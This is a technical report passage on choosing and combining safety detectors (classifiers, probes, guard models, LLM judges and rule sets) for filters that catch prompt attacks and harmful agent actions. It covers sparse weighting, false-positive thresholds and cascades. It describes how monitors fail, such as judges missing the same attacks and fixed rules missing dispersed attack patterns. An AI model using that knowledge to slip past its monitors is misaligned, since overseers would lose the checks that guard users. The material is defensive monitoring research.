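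Dropping classifiers can even improve accuracy when a combiner has too many weights for its data. Sen and Erdogan's second pool had 154 support vector machines that differed only in their settings. On a vowel-recognition dataset with 11 classes, the combiner that links all class scores had more than 18,000 weights to fit from about 500 examples. Its error was 8.57% with all 154 machines and 6.10% with group sparsity, which kept only one or two. The plain weighted sum had only 154 weights, and the L1 penalty raised its error on the same dataset from 6.91% to 9.88%. On the other five datasets, the plain sum did about equally well with either penalty.

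Özgür and colleagues pruned harder, comparing an ensemble of all 200 decision trees with one of about 20 on 11 datasets. The smaller ensemble was less accurate on eight datasets and more accurate on three, averaging 90.3% against 91.4% for the full one. Its largest loss was 5.6 percentage points, on a medical dataset with only about 20 test examples in each of the ten rounds. On NSL-KDD, a collection of network intrusions and the dataset closest to misuse detection, the smaller ensemble got 98.5% right and the full one 97.7%, but a single tree trained on its own got 99.8%.

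These pools contained many similar classifiers. Sen and Erdogan's 130 included ten of each type, trained on overlapping data, so the 67 that remained still averaged about five per type. A provider's pool might contain a prompt classifier, a few probes, two guard models and a prompted judge, which differ far more from one another. Cutting 130 classifiers to 67 without losing accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a provider could cut ten detectors to five.

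### The selected set changes easily

Gene data offer a test with less duplication. In *View selection in multi-view stacking* (van Loon, Fokkema and colleagues, 2020), each classifier uses a different set of genes, and a combiner weights their predictions. The researchers compared seven combiners, all with non-negative weights, on two medical datasets. The first has 127 people, 85 of them with colitis, and 356 gene sets. The second has 60 breast tumours and 354 gene sets, and the task is to predict whether the cancer came back.

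They also measured how stable the selection was, using a score that is 1 if every fit keeps the same gene sets and about 0 if the selections overlap no more than they would by chance.

| Combiner | Colitis: accuracy | Kept | Stability | Breast cancer: accuracy | Kept | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (LASSO) | 96.3% | 10.7 | 0.54 | 66.0% | 3.6 | 0.33 |
| Reweighted L1 | 95.5% | 7.4 | 0.49 | 65.2% | 2.6 | 0.31 |
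| L1 plus ridge | 95.6% | 40.0 | 0.61 | 64.7% | 13.1 | 0.40 |
| Ridge | 94.8% | 132.7 | 0.64 | 65.3% | 52.1 | 0.48 |
| Convex weights, no penalty | 94.0% | 242.0 | 0.46 | 68.2% | 298.6 | 0.12 |
| Adding one at a time | 92.8% | 2.6 | 0.20 | 63.3% | 3.1 | 0.26 |
| Stability selection | 92.3% | 2.0 | 0.38 | 54.0% | 1.5 | 0.11 |

The non-negative LASSO was the most accurate combiner on the colitis data, using about 11 of 356 gene sets. On the breast cancer data it came second, using fewer than four. The differences in accuracy there are small compared with the variation between repetitions, and always guessing the more common outcome would be right 53% of the time. Still, the LASSO did about as well as combiners that kept many times more gene sets.

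However, the LASSO did not keep the same gene sets each time. Its selection stability was only 0.54 on one dataset and 0.33 on the other, even though the scores come from ten-fold cross-validation, where any two fits in one round shared about nine-tenths of their training data. Combiners that kept more gene sets were mostly more stable. Van Loon and colleagues connect this to an earlier theorem that sparse algorithms are generally not stable.

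The selection can be unstable without harming accuracy when two detectors are nearly interchangeable and new inputs resemble the validation data. The fit may then keep either one, so the detector it drops is not necessarily worse. The provider can check how stable the selection is by refitting the weights on many random halves of the validation data and counting how often each detector gets a non-zero weight.

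Stability selection turns that count into a rule by keeping only the features selected in a large enough share of the fits. It had the lowest accuracy on both gene datasets, and its selections were unstable. Near-duplicates may be part of the reason. If two detectors are equally good and each fit keeps one of them at random, each appears in only about half of the fits, and a rule that requires 60% drops both. The counts are therefore more useful as a warning than as a way to choose detectors.

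Unlike the other fits, the fit with convex weights kept only about three sources in simulations with ten informative sources when there were more examples than sources, and about 90 when there were fewer. A provider with ten detectors and thousands of examples is in the first situation. In the simulations, requiring the weights to sum to one probably set the weights of some informative sources to zero, since many weak, complementary sources need a total weight well above one. The convex fit often had the lowest accuracy there, which is another reason to drop the sum constraint during fitting.

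Choosing λ for accuracy can also leave too many members. Liu (2014), in *An Aggregation Method for Sparse Logistic Regression*, simulated 300 examples with 5,000 features, of which five mattered. L1-penalised logistic regression found all five but also kept about 90 irrelevant ones, and about 100 when there were 10,000 features. A provider with ten detectors cannot keep that many useless ones, but it can keep some for the same reason. A useless member with a tiny weight hardly affects accuracy, so cross-validation may not remove it. A provider that wants few monitors should decide how much detection it is willing to lose, then choose the smallest set that loses no more than that.

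### What theory predicts for ten detectors

One possible benefit of sparsity is statistical, since fewer weights should mean less overfitting. For convex weights this benefit is small. Define the excess error as the expected loss of the fitted weights minus the expected loss of the best convex weights. Li and colleagues show that, for common losses, fitting m convex weights on n examples gives an excess error of order

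√(log m / n),

with no sparsity penalty at all. For ten detectors and 10,000 examples this is about 0.015, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the loss. For three detectors it would be 0.010, and for 130 it would be 0.022. Even a provider that knew in advance which three of its ten detectors to use would therefore improve the bound by only about 0.005.

The number of detectors, m, matters only through its logarithm because the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. A weighted average of chance errors can't be larger than the largest of them. So if no single detector looks much better or worse on the validation data than it really is, no convex combination does either when the loss is linear, and similar reasoning covers other common losses. The largest of m chance errors grows roughly as the square root of log m.

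A better bound applies if the best weights use only s of the m detectors and the measured loss curves upwards enough around those weights. The excess error is then of order s log m / n, which is about 0.0007 with s = 3, m = 10 and n = 10,000. The plain fit achieves this rate without knowing s, and Li and colleagues think a sparsity penalty could improve on it only slightly. Near-duplicate detectors weaken the bound, because moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the loss.

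The L1 penalty has weaker guarantees than a direct limit on the number of members. Dalalyan and Tsybakov (2008), in *Aggregation by Exponential Weighting, Sharp PAC-Bayesian Bounds and Sparsity*, note that the LASSO reaches the best possible rates only if the functions it combines satisfy very restrictive conditions. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights needs no such conditions, but it is computationally feasible only in very small problems. A pool of ten detectors is small enough for a provider to try every subset and get the better guarantee.

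Their own proposal, exponential weighting, averages over many candidate sets of weights and gives more influence to those that fit well. Its only condition on the functions is that they share a common scale. In general, though, an average of many sparse candidates is not sparse. Liu, who uses a similar average for logistic regression, notes that the exact version makes every weight non-zero. A filter built this way would predict well, but it would have to run every detector.

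With ten detectors and thousands of examples, the main reason to use sparse weights is that running fewer detectors costs less. The statistical case for sparsity is stronger when harmful examples are scarce. With 500 attacks instead of 10,000 examples, √(log 10 / n) rises to about 0.07.

### Why average error is the wrong target

The experiments on gene data, decision trees and Sen and Erdogan's pools measured overall accuracy or similar averages. None measured the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate, which a provider needs to know before it drops a detector.

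Average error and detection rate under a false-positive limit can rank detectors in opposite orders. Suppose detectors A and B give only yes-or-no answers. A flags 95% of harmful inputs and 0.5% of benign ones, while B flags 60% and 0.05%. On validation data with equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs, A is wrong on 2.75% of examples and B on about 20%, so minimising average error favours A. But if the limit on false positives is 0.1%, the provider cannot use A alone, but can use B, which catches 60% of harmful inputs. In traffic where one input in 1,000 is harmful, about 16% of A's alarms would be true, against 55% of B's.

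Average error favours A because its extra false positives are only 0.45% of the benign examples. Squared error and logistic loss also count the many benign examples that score far below any threshold the provider might use, although only the few highest-scoring benign examples matter for a limit of 0.1%. The choice of measure also changed which method did best in the gene experiments, where ridge had the best AUC on the colitis data, at 0.992, but the LASSO was more accurate.

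Kramár and colleagues give false positives more weight in the loss when they choose a probe. This helps, but it does not hold the false-positive rate to a set value. A provider with a definite limit on that rate needs a method that starts from the limit.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Neyman–Pearson classification minimises the share of attacks missed while keeping the false-positive rate at or below a limit α. The true false-positive rate is unknown, so the provider can only require that it not exceed α with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure, such as 5%.

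The obvious method, choosing the lowest threshold that meets the false-positive limit on validation data, gives an actual false-positive rate above the limit about half the time. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples and chose a threshold on each so that at most 5% of the benign examples exceeded it. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation did no better. When the benign scores in a sample are low by chance, the chosen threshold is too low.

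Tong and colleagues correct this with a stricter threshold:

1. Set aside n benign examples that played no part in training the detectors or fitting the weights.
2. Compute the combined score of each and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, so that at most n − k of these examples exceed it.
4. Choose the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, where

v(k) = Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j),

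and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n.

The formula comes from the binomial distribution. Let s be the score that exactly a share α of all benign traffic exceeds. The chosen threshold is too low only if it lies below s, which requires at least k of the n examples to score below s. Each example does so independently with probability 1 − α, and v(k) is the probability that at least k do. The result holds for any detectors and any distribution of scores.

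The strictest choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest benign score and leaves no false alarms in the sample. Its chance of failure is (1 − α)^n, so the method needs at least

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

benign examples. For α = 5% and δ = 5% that is 59. For a limit of 0.1% with the same confidence, it is 2,995. In other words, zero false alarms in 2,995 benign examples supports a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. With fewer examples, even a threshold that flags none of them is not strict enough to give the guarantee.

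More benign data let the provider use a lower threshold. The table applies the method to a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence. Its last column gives approximate detection rates for the simulated scores of Tong and colleagues, which follow two bell curves with means two standard deviations apart.

| Benign examples held out | False alarms allowed | Average true false-positive rate | Detection rate in the simulated case |
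|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.040% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 13% |
| Unlimited | – | 0.100% | 14% |

With 10,000 benign examples, the obvious method would allow ten false alarms and exceed the limit 58% of the time, while the guaranteed method allows four. The detection rates are low because these simulated classes overlap a lot, but the pattern is general. The minimum sample gives a valid threshold that is much stricter than necessary, and collecting more benign conversations raises detection without changing the detectors.

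The requirement applies only to the benign examples that set the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee does not require a minimum amount of training data. A filter trained on poor data misses more attacks, but its false-positive rate stays within the limit.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the method to multi-dimensional arrays in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, and *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends it to classes ordered by severity. The extension sets thresholds one after another to limit how often serious cases are classified as milder ones. A provider could use it to separate benign, borderline and severe requests, but would need enough labelled examples of each class it wants to protect.

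Wrong labels can make the threshold too strict. Suppose a provider treats 10,000 real conversations as benign, but one in 1,000 is an attack. The sample then contains about ten attacks, probably with some of the highest scores. Since the method lets only four examples exceed the threshold, it may place the threshold above several real attacks. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that label errors make the standard method too conservative and gives a correction that lowers the threshold. Because the limit is so low, a provider can also have people read the few highest-scoring conversations and remove the attacks.

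The examples must also be independent. Messages from one conversation resemble each other, so 3,000 messages from 150 conversations carry much less information than 3,000 messages from separate conversations. The guarantee also covers only benign traffic that resembles the sample. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* adapts the approach to medical data that have shifted since training.

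### Choosing detectors and threshold on the same data

The figure of 2,995 applies to one filter that the provider fixed beforehand. If the provider compares many subsets of detectors on the same benign examples, one subset may have no false alarms by luck.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable chance of failure by the number of candidates. For the 1,023 subsets of ten detectors, each candidate gets δ = 0.05 / 1,023, or about 0.00005. The number of benign examples needed, again with no false alarms, becomes

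log(0.05 / 1,023) / log(0.999) ≈ 9,922.

For the 175 subsets with at most three detectors, the number is 8,157. The requirement grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a thousand times as many candidates require only about three times as much data.

Using a separate set of benign examples usually takes less data than correcting for the number of subsets tried. The provider can choose the subset and weights on one part of the data, then set the threshold on at least 2,995 unused benign examples. It can try any number of subsets on the first part without a correction. If chance leads it to a poor choice there, the filter will catch fewer attacks than expected, but the false-positive rate will still stay within the limit.

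The Bonferroni figure also assumes that each subset comes with fixed weights. If the provider fits the weights on the same benign examples, the number of candidates is infinite. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, give a guarantee that covers every convex combination of m classifiers at once. They replace the yes-or-no false alarm with a smooth convex measure that is never smaller, and require it to stay below α − κ/√n on n benign examples. The safety margin depends on

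κ = 4√2 · L · √(log(2m/δ)),

where L is the steepest slope of the smooth measure.

This guarantee is far too cautious for a strict filter. With ten detectors, L = 1 and 95% confidence, κ is about 13.8. For a limit of 0.1%, the provider would need more than 190 million benign examples before α − κ/√n rose above zero. With three detectors, it would still need about 150 million. A held-out threshold set takes only thousands of examples, because its guarantee covers just the one filter the provider uses.

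Rigollet and Tong also bound how much worse the fitted weights can be at detection than the best weights, as measured by the smooth loss. This bound shrinks only if the numbers of benign and harmful examples both grow. Benign examples are easy to collect from ordinary traffic, so harmful examples are more likely to run short.

If a full set of ten detectors catches 80% of 500 attacks and a set of three catches 79%, the gap is five attacks. The full set might catch 15 attacks that the small set misses, while the small set catches ten that the full set misses. Chance could easily produce that split if the two sets were equally good. With 10,000 attacks and the same percentages, the split would be 300 to 200, which chance would almost never produce. A provider with a few hundred labelled attacks can therefore tell whether a smaller set is much worse, but not whether its detection rate is one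 percentage point lower.

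## How many LLM safety detectors a filter needs on fixed test sets

Tests of LLM safety detectors suggest that two or three detectors give a filter most of the benefit of a larger set, as long as they miss different attacks. Adding more detectors of the same kind helps little and can make the filter less accurate. However, none of these tests used an L1 penalty to choose detectors, and none kept false positives to the 0.1% that a strict filter may need.

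### When a second detector helps

An attack gets past a veto rule only if every detector misses it. Let p_1 and p_2 be the miss rates of two detectors, meaning the shares of attacks that each fails to flag. The share that both miss is

p_1 p_2 + r √(p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. This follows from the definition of a correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance of the two results is the share of attacks that both detectors miss, minus p_1 p_2. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p_1(1 − p_1)) and √(p_2(1 − p_2)), gives r.

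Suppose each detector misses 10% of attacks.

| Correlation of misses | Attacks that both miss | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 23% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

When the miss rates differ, the weaker detector can be useless at a much lower correlation. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the highest correlation that two miss rates allow. For p_1 ≤ p_2 it is

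√(p_1(1 − p_2) / (p_2(1 − p_1))).

If two detectors miss 5% and 20% of attacks, the correlation between their misses can be at most 0.46. At that value, the weaker detector misses every attack that the stronger one misses, so adding it catches no more attacks. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore close to the worst case for this pair, although it would be moderate for two equally good detectors.

False positives add up under a veto, so the provider also has to raise both thresholds, which makes each detector miss more attacks. Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 14% at a rate of 0.05%. Two of these detectors, each set to a rate of 0.05%, together flag at most 0.1% of benign inputs. They both miss 2% of attacks if their misses are uncorrelated and 8% if the correlation is 0.5. Above a correlation of about 0.67, they both miss more than 10%, and the provider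 would do better with one detector at the lower threshold.

### Judges tend to miss the same attacks

Yang measured these correlations for five checks on AI agents, models that use tools to do things like run commands or change a database. The checks read each proposed action before the agent carries it out. One was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were LLM judges. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

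Two judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, and 5.2% got past both. If their misses had been independent, only 1.1% would have. By the formula above, the correlation between their misses was about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

The counts depend on how human-review verdicts are treated. The table shows how many of the 560 harmful actions were missed, with a range where several pairs fit the description.

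| Checks combined | Missed, if review counts as a catch | Missed, if review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 5 to 49 | 27 to 53 |
| Three judges from one vendor | 26 | 32 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 |
| Rules and one judge | 2 to 10 | 7 to 14 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2 |

If review counts as a miss, the rules combined with any one judge miss fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. The four judges do better in the other column, where review doesn't count as a miss, largely because one of them, GPT-5.5, sent 47 harmful actions to review, which helps only if a human is there to deal with them.

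Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent checks that would produce it. This number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. With review counted as a miss, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks and four judges to 1.65, while the rules and one judge together were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

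Judges from different companies still tended to miss the same actions. On two of the three collections of actions, Yang added a judge from DeepSeek. Its misses had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with the other judges' misses (0.40 to 0.50 with review counted as a miss), but only about 0.06 with the rules' misses. The correlations between judges are similar to the 0.30 to 0.75 that Yang quotes from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a test of seven safeguards against jailbreaks.

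A check's own miss rate poorly predicted how much it added. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the larger rule set caught none of the actions missed by both the original rules and any three of the judges. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, caught a few that three judges had missed. The weakest detector in the earlier three-detector example was useful for the same reason, its low correlation with the others.

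Individual miss rates also changed a lot between rounds of testing. One version of Claude Sonnet missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. An earlier version, tested under slightly different conditions, missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. But in every full round on these actions, the judges' misses were correlated with one another and nearly uncorrelated with the rules' misses. This suggests choosing detectors that work in different ways and refitting their weights whenever a vendor changes a model.

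The evidence for the rules has weak points. Developers had tuned them on one of the three collections and patched them after tests on another. On the third, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions. Yang found no clear correlation between the rules' misses and the judges', but there were too few joint misses to establish independence. On 558 risky shell scripts from another research team, the rules missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On those scripts, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

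Part of the correlation between judges may arise because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang estimates that this accounts for 32% to 62% of the correlation, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts review. If difficulty is the main cause, changing a judge's vendor or prompt will help little, because the same actions will remain hard.

### Weighted combinations of judges

In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) ran the test closest to the convex weighting described earlier. They combined the scores of up to four LLM judges from a pool of five, with weights that sum to one. They used a grid search to pick the weights and threshold with the highest F1, and five-fold cross-validation to test the result on prompts the search had not used.

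The data were 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots in Singapore and 159 attacks that an LLM had written and revised. The last column of the table counts the combinations that did better than every combination made by removing one of their judges.

| Judges combined | Best F1 | Combinations that improved on their best smaller subset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | – |
| 2 | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
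| 3 | 0.901 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0 of 5 |

If the filter catches about 130 of the 159 attacks, raising F1 from 0.880 to 0.901 means about seven fewer errors on 929 prompts, and the third judge accounts for fewer than two of those. The true gains may be smaller, because each figure in the table is the best of five or ten results.

In principle, adding a fourth judge cannot make the fit worse, because the search could set its weight to zero. If the grid allowed that, the lower scores on held-out prompts come from overfitting. Each fit had only about 127 attacks to learn from, and an extra judge makes it easier to fit the quirks of those attacks. A filter with fewer judges would probably have been more accurate here and used less compute.

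When scores are coarse, the exact weights matter less than the choice of judges. Le and colleagues turn each verdict and its stated confidence into one of six scores (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1), so many different weights produce the same decisions. For example, with two judges and a threshold of 0.8, weights of (0.4, 0.6) and (0.45, 0.55) flag the same combinations of scores.

The best pair was GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 mini, and the best three added Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku took 5.9 seconds per prompt and GPT-5.1 took 4.0, so adding Haiku delays the result by almost two seconds even when all judges run in parallel. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the five judges, to the best pair raised F1 by 0.0025, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash lowered it by 0.008. These differences could be due to chance, but they agree with Yang's finding that a check's individual accuracy does not determine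 what it adds.

Detectors with similar F1 scores can also have very different false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.1 caught 79% of attacks, and the precision and detection rates that Le and colleagues report imply about 3 false positives among the 770 harmless prompts (0.4%). Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite caught 87%, but its figures imply about 30 false positives (3.9%). A provider with a strict limit on false positives could use GPT-5.1 at this threshold but not Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, although their F1 scores differ by only 0.03.

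All five judges worked from the same instructions, which may have made their mistakes more alike. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether using different models helps when the instructions are the same. They compared committees of three different small models, drawn from a pool of six, with committees of three copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Both kinds of committee decided by majority vote and judged five target models' replies to 5,000 prompts. A much larger model supplied the reference labels.

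For the committees of different models, the table shows the median over all 20 possible choices of three.

| Model whose replies were judged | Different models: detection rate | False-positive rate | Three copies: detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 3.5% | 49.6% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 4.7% | 51.4% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 2.9% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
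| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 10.8% | 37.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 12.9% | 36.6% | 4.8% |

Neither kind of committee was clearly better. On every target, the one that caught more harmful replies also had more false positives. Changing a single detector's threshold can produce the same tradeoff, so these figures don't show that diversity improved the filter. The comparison would be clearer if both committees had the same false-positive rate and if the test included copies of each of the six models, not only Llama.

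Individual cases show why copies of the same model can fail together. In one reply, phi-4 wrote a story about humiliating a boy, which the reference model labelled harmful. All three copies of Llama passed it. In a mixed committee, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 flagged it and outvoted Llama.

A majority vote needs two of the three judges to agree, so a single judge that recognises a rare attack cannot block it. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for web agents, also notes that flagging on any alarm catches more than a majority vote but risks more false positives. In Chen and colleagues' results, the share of replies that were harmful rose with each additional vote, most sharply between one vote and two. A lone vote was usually a weak signal, which limits how much a provider can gain by acting on every alarm.

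### Drawing a few classifiers from a pool of nine

Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, tested how many small classifiers a filter has to run. Their system, BAGEL, contains nine copies of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, each fine-tuned on a different dataset of malicious prompts. For each new prompt, the system:

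1. draws n of the nine classifiers at random;
2. shifts each classifier's score so that its own best threshold falls at 0.5;
3. averages the shifted scores and flags the prompt if the average is above 0.5.

A second version adds a router, a 66-million-parameter model that predicts which classifier suits the prompt best. The system runs that classifier and draws the other n − 1 at random.

The first version of the study, from February 2026, tested BAGEL on held-out parts of the nine datasets that had supplied its training data. Going from five classifiers to nine reduced missed attacks only from about 9.6% to 8.0%, and false positives from 6.7% to 5.1%. A later version used 5,340 prompts from five other sources, with these F1 scores:

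| Classifiers run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Router and random draw | 0.747 | 0.752 | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.766 | 0.764 |

With random draws, five classifiers came within 0.007 of all nine. With the router, three classifiers did slightly better than all nine, perhaps because averaging more classifiers dilutes the score of the best-suited one.

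The error rates were much higher on the new sources. Five randomly drawn classifiers missed 34.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 30.7% of harmless prompts. The router with three classifiers missed 32.5% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. At least 19% of the harmless prompts imitated jailbreaks, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false positives. But even the first version's false positive rate of 5.1% is about 50 times a limit of 0.1%.

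F1 is also a poor measure on this test set because 79% of the prompts were malicious. Flagging every prompt would have scored 0.886, higher than any version of BAGEL. Balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts passed, is a fairer measure. BAGEL scored 0.694 with the router, while ShieldGemma, a single 2-billion-parameter guard model, scored 0.751. ShieldGemma missed 43% of attacks but wrongly flagged only 6.8% of harmless prompts. A provider with a strict limit on false positives has more reason to start from ShieldGemma, though it costs more to run.

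BAGEL's active classifiers change with each prompt, unlike those in a fixed sparse weighting. All nine therefore have to stay available, which takes 9.4 GB of storage, whereas a provider using a fixed weighting could delete the unused ones. Choosing at random also doesn't use what validation data might show about which classifiers duplicate each other.

Apart from luck in the draws, at least one fixed set of five classifiers must have a balanced accuracy as high as the random draws' average of 0.675. There are 126 ways to choose five classifiers from nine, and the probability that a random draw flags a prompt is the share of those sets that would flag it. The random draws' detection and false-positive rates are therefore averages over the 126 fixed sets. The provider would still have to use validation data to find a set that does this well, and the best set on that data might not be the best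 on new sources.

Hassan and colleagues also tested BAGEL on whole conversations, in which an attack can spread over several turns, and found that five classifiers were not enough. Five classifiers missed 10.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 74.8% of harmless conversations. All nine missed 15.5% and wrongly flagged 50.8%. Using all nine raised balanced accuracy from about 0.57 to 0.67, a much larger gain than one would expect from the F1 scores for single prompts.

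They then trained a tenth classifier on examples from WildJailbreak, one of the sources in the new test set. When the router chose only one classifier, F1 on other WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.70 to 0.92. The gain shrank as the filter averaged more classifiers, since most of them had never trained on such attacks. F1 overstates the filter's performance here too, because flagging every prompt in that set would score 0.95. Even so, if a weighting had dropped this classifier because WildJailbreak attacks were rare in the validation data, the filter would have lost most of the improvement.

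### Concentrated and dispersed attacks

The number of detectors a filter needs also depends on how varied the attacks are. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) examined this for rules that check the sequence of tools an AI agent uses. Each rule raises an alarm if a forbidden call follows a certain set of tool calls within a few steps, such as a transfer soon after a balance check.

Suppose each rule covers one attack pattern, and each attack follows one pattern. The share of attacks that n rules can catch is then at most

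q_1 + q_2 + … + q_n,

where q_1 is the share of attacks that follow the most common pattern, q_2 the share for the second most common, and so on. If 70% of attacks follow one pattern and 20% another, two rules can catch 90%. If attacks are spread evenly over 20 patterns, two rules can catch only 10%, and reaching 90% takes 18.

Zhang measured how dispersed the attacks were with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i.

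The entropy of attack patterns is zero if every attack follows the same pattern and log₂ m if attacks are spread evenly over m patterns. Zhang derived eight rules from 847 recorded attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini, then ran a set of attacks on agents using eight models. On the four models with an entropy below 0.4, the rules caught 50% to 75% of attacks. On two Gemini models with an entropy above 2.6, they caught 13% and 6%. New rules derived from attacks on Gemini did no better on those two models.

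The pattern is plausible, but it comes from only eight models. Zhang calculated the entropy only from attacks that the rules had missed, so it does not describe all the attacks each agent faced. The calculated limits are also less reliable than the observed detection rates. For one Gemini model, the study gives 27% as the most that eight rules could catch, yet the seven largest groups of similar attacks contain 40% of the missed attacks.

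Zhang's limit applies to fixed rules, not to trained classifiers, which can recognise several kinds of attack. The same reasoning still matters for classifiers that specialise. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the first Prompt Guard caught every internet jailbreak but few of those written by an attacking LLM. On a validation set of only internet jailbreaks, this one detector would appear to be enough, and an L1 fit could drop every detector able to catch the LLM-written ones.

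A provider can measure detection separately for each attack family. If a small set of detectors matches the full set on average but catches far less of one family, the average depends on how common that family was in the validation data. Changing that family's share of the data and refitting the filter would show whether the choice of detectors also depends on that share.

### The missing test of L1 selection

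Searches of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that uses an L1 penalty to select from a pool of LLM misuse detectors. Several studies use similar methods. *MIPIAD* (2026) trains a logistic model on the outputs of prompt-injection detectors, and *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) uses a neural network to weight the predictions of several detectors. Neither method is designed to reduce how many detectors have to run.

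The closest example of detector selection is *EnsemHalDet* (2026), which looks for hallucinations (made-up content) rather than harmful content in the output of models that process images and text. It shortlists up to 40 detectors by individual performance, then adds detectors from that list one at a time until AUC stops improving or it has ten. A logistic model combines the selected detectors. This directly limits the number of active detectors, but a set chosen by AUC may not be the best one at a very low false-positive rate.

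*Gate AI* (2026) combines several prompt-injection detectors and uses one threshold for 16 public benchmarks. The threshold was chosen to keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%, and at that setting F1 was 97.4%. A combination that works well at a 1% limit may not be the best at a stricter limit of 0.1%.

The studies above also have too few harmless examples to test a false-positive limit of 0.1%. Yang had 379 harmless actions, Le and colleagues had 770 harmless prompts, and Hassan and colleagues had 1,097 harmless examples in the later test. Even if a filter produced no false positives, it would have to be tested on 2,995 independent harmless examples to support that limit with 95% confidence, as calculated in the previous section.

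A direct test would start with about ten detectors of different kinds, such as prompt classifiers, probes, guard models and judges, and store their scores for the same inputs. Researchers could fit an L1-penalised logistic model at several penalty strengths and compare each set of detectors it selects with the best set of the same size, found by trying every subset. They would set each filter's threshold on separate benign traffic, then compare detection rates on new attacks, both overall and by attack family. They would need several thousand labelled attacks to detect a difference of one percentage point. Running the judges on all those inputs would probably use most of the compute.

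## Switching monitors off for good versus running them only when needed

A detector with zero weight stays off for every input. A provider can instead keep all its detectors and run the compute-intensive ones only on suspicious inputs. The usual arrangement is a cascade, in which a lightweight first detector scores all traffic and the other detectors run only on inputs that score above a low threshold. A cascade chooses detectors separately for each input, as BAGEL does with its router.

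### What each arrangement costs

Let c_j be the cost of running detector j on one input. A fixed sparse filter runs the same set A of active monitors on all traffic, so its cost per input is

C_fixed = Σ_{j∈A} c_j.

In a cascade, detector 1 runs on every input, and a second set B runs only on the share q that detector 1 escalates. The average cost is

C_cascade = c_1 + q Σ_{j∈B} c_j.

Suppose one detector uses 1 unit of compute per input and four others use 20 each. Running all five on every input uses 81 units per input. A fixed filter that runs the first detector and one of the others uses 1 + 20 = 21. A cascade that runs the first detector on every input and sends the 5% it finds suspicious to the other four uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 80 = 5, and each suspicious input gets five scores instead of two. The cascade uses less compute than the fixed filter as long as it escalates less than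 25% of inputs.

The escalated share is

q = πD_1 + (1 − π)F_1,

where π is the share of inputs that are harmful, and D_1 and F_1 are the first stage's detection and false-positive rates. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, attacks add at most 0.1 percentage points to q. Escalating 5% of traffic therefore means a first-stage false-positive rate of about 5%. Few providers could block that much harmless traffic, but here a false positive only costs some computation and delay.

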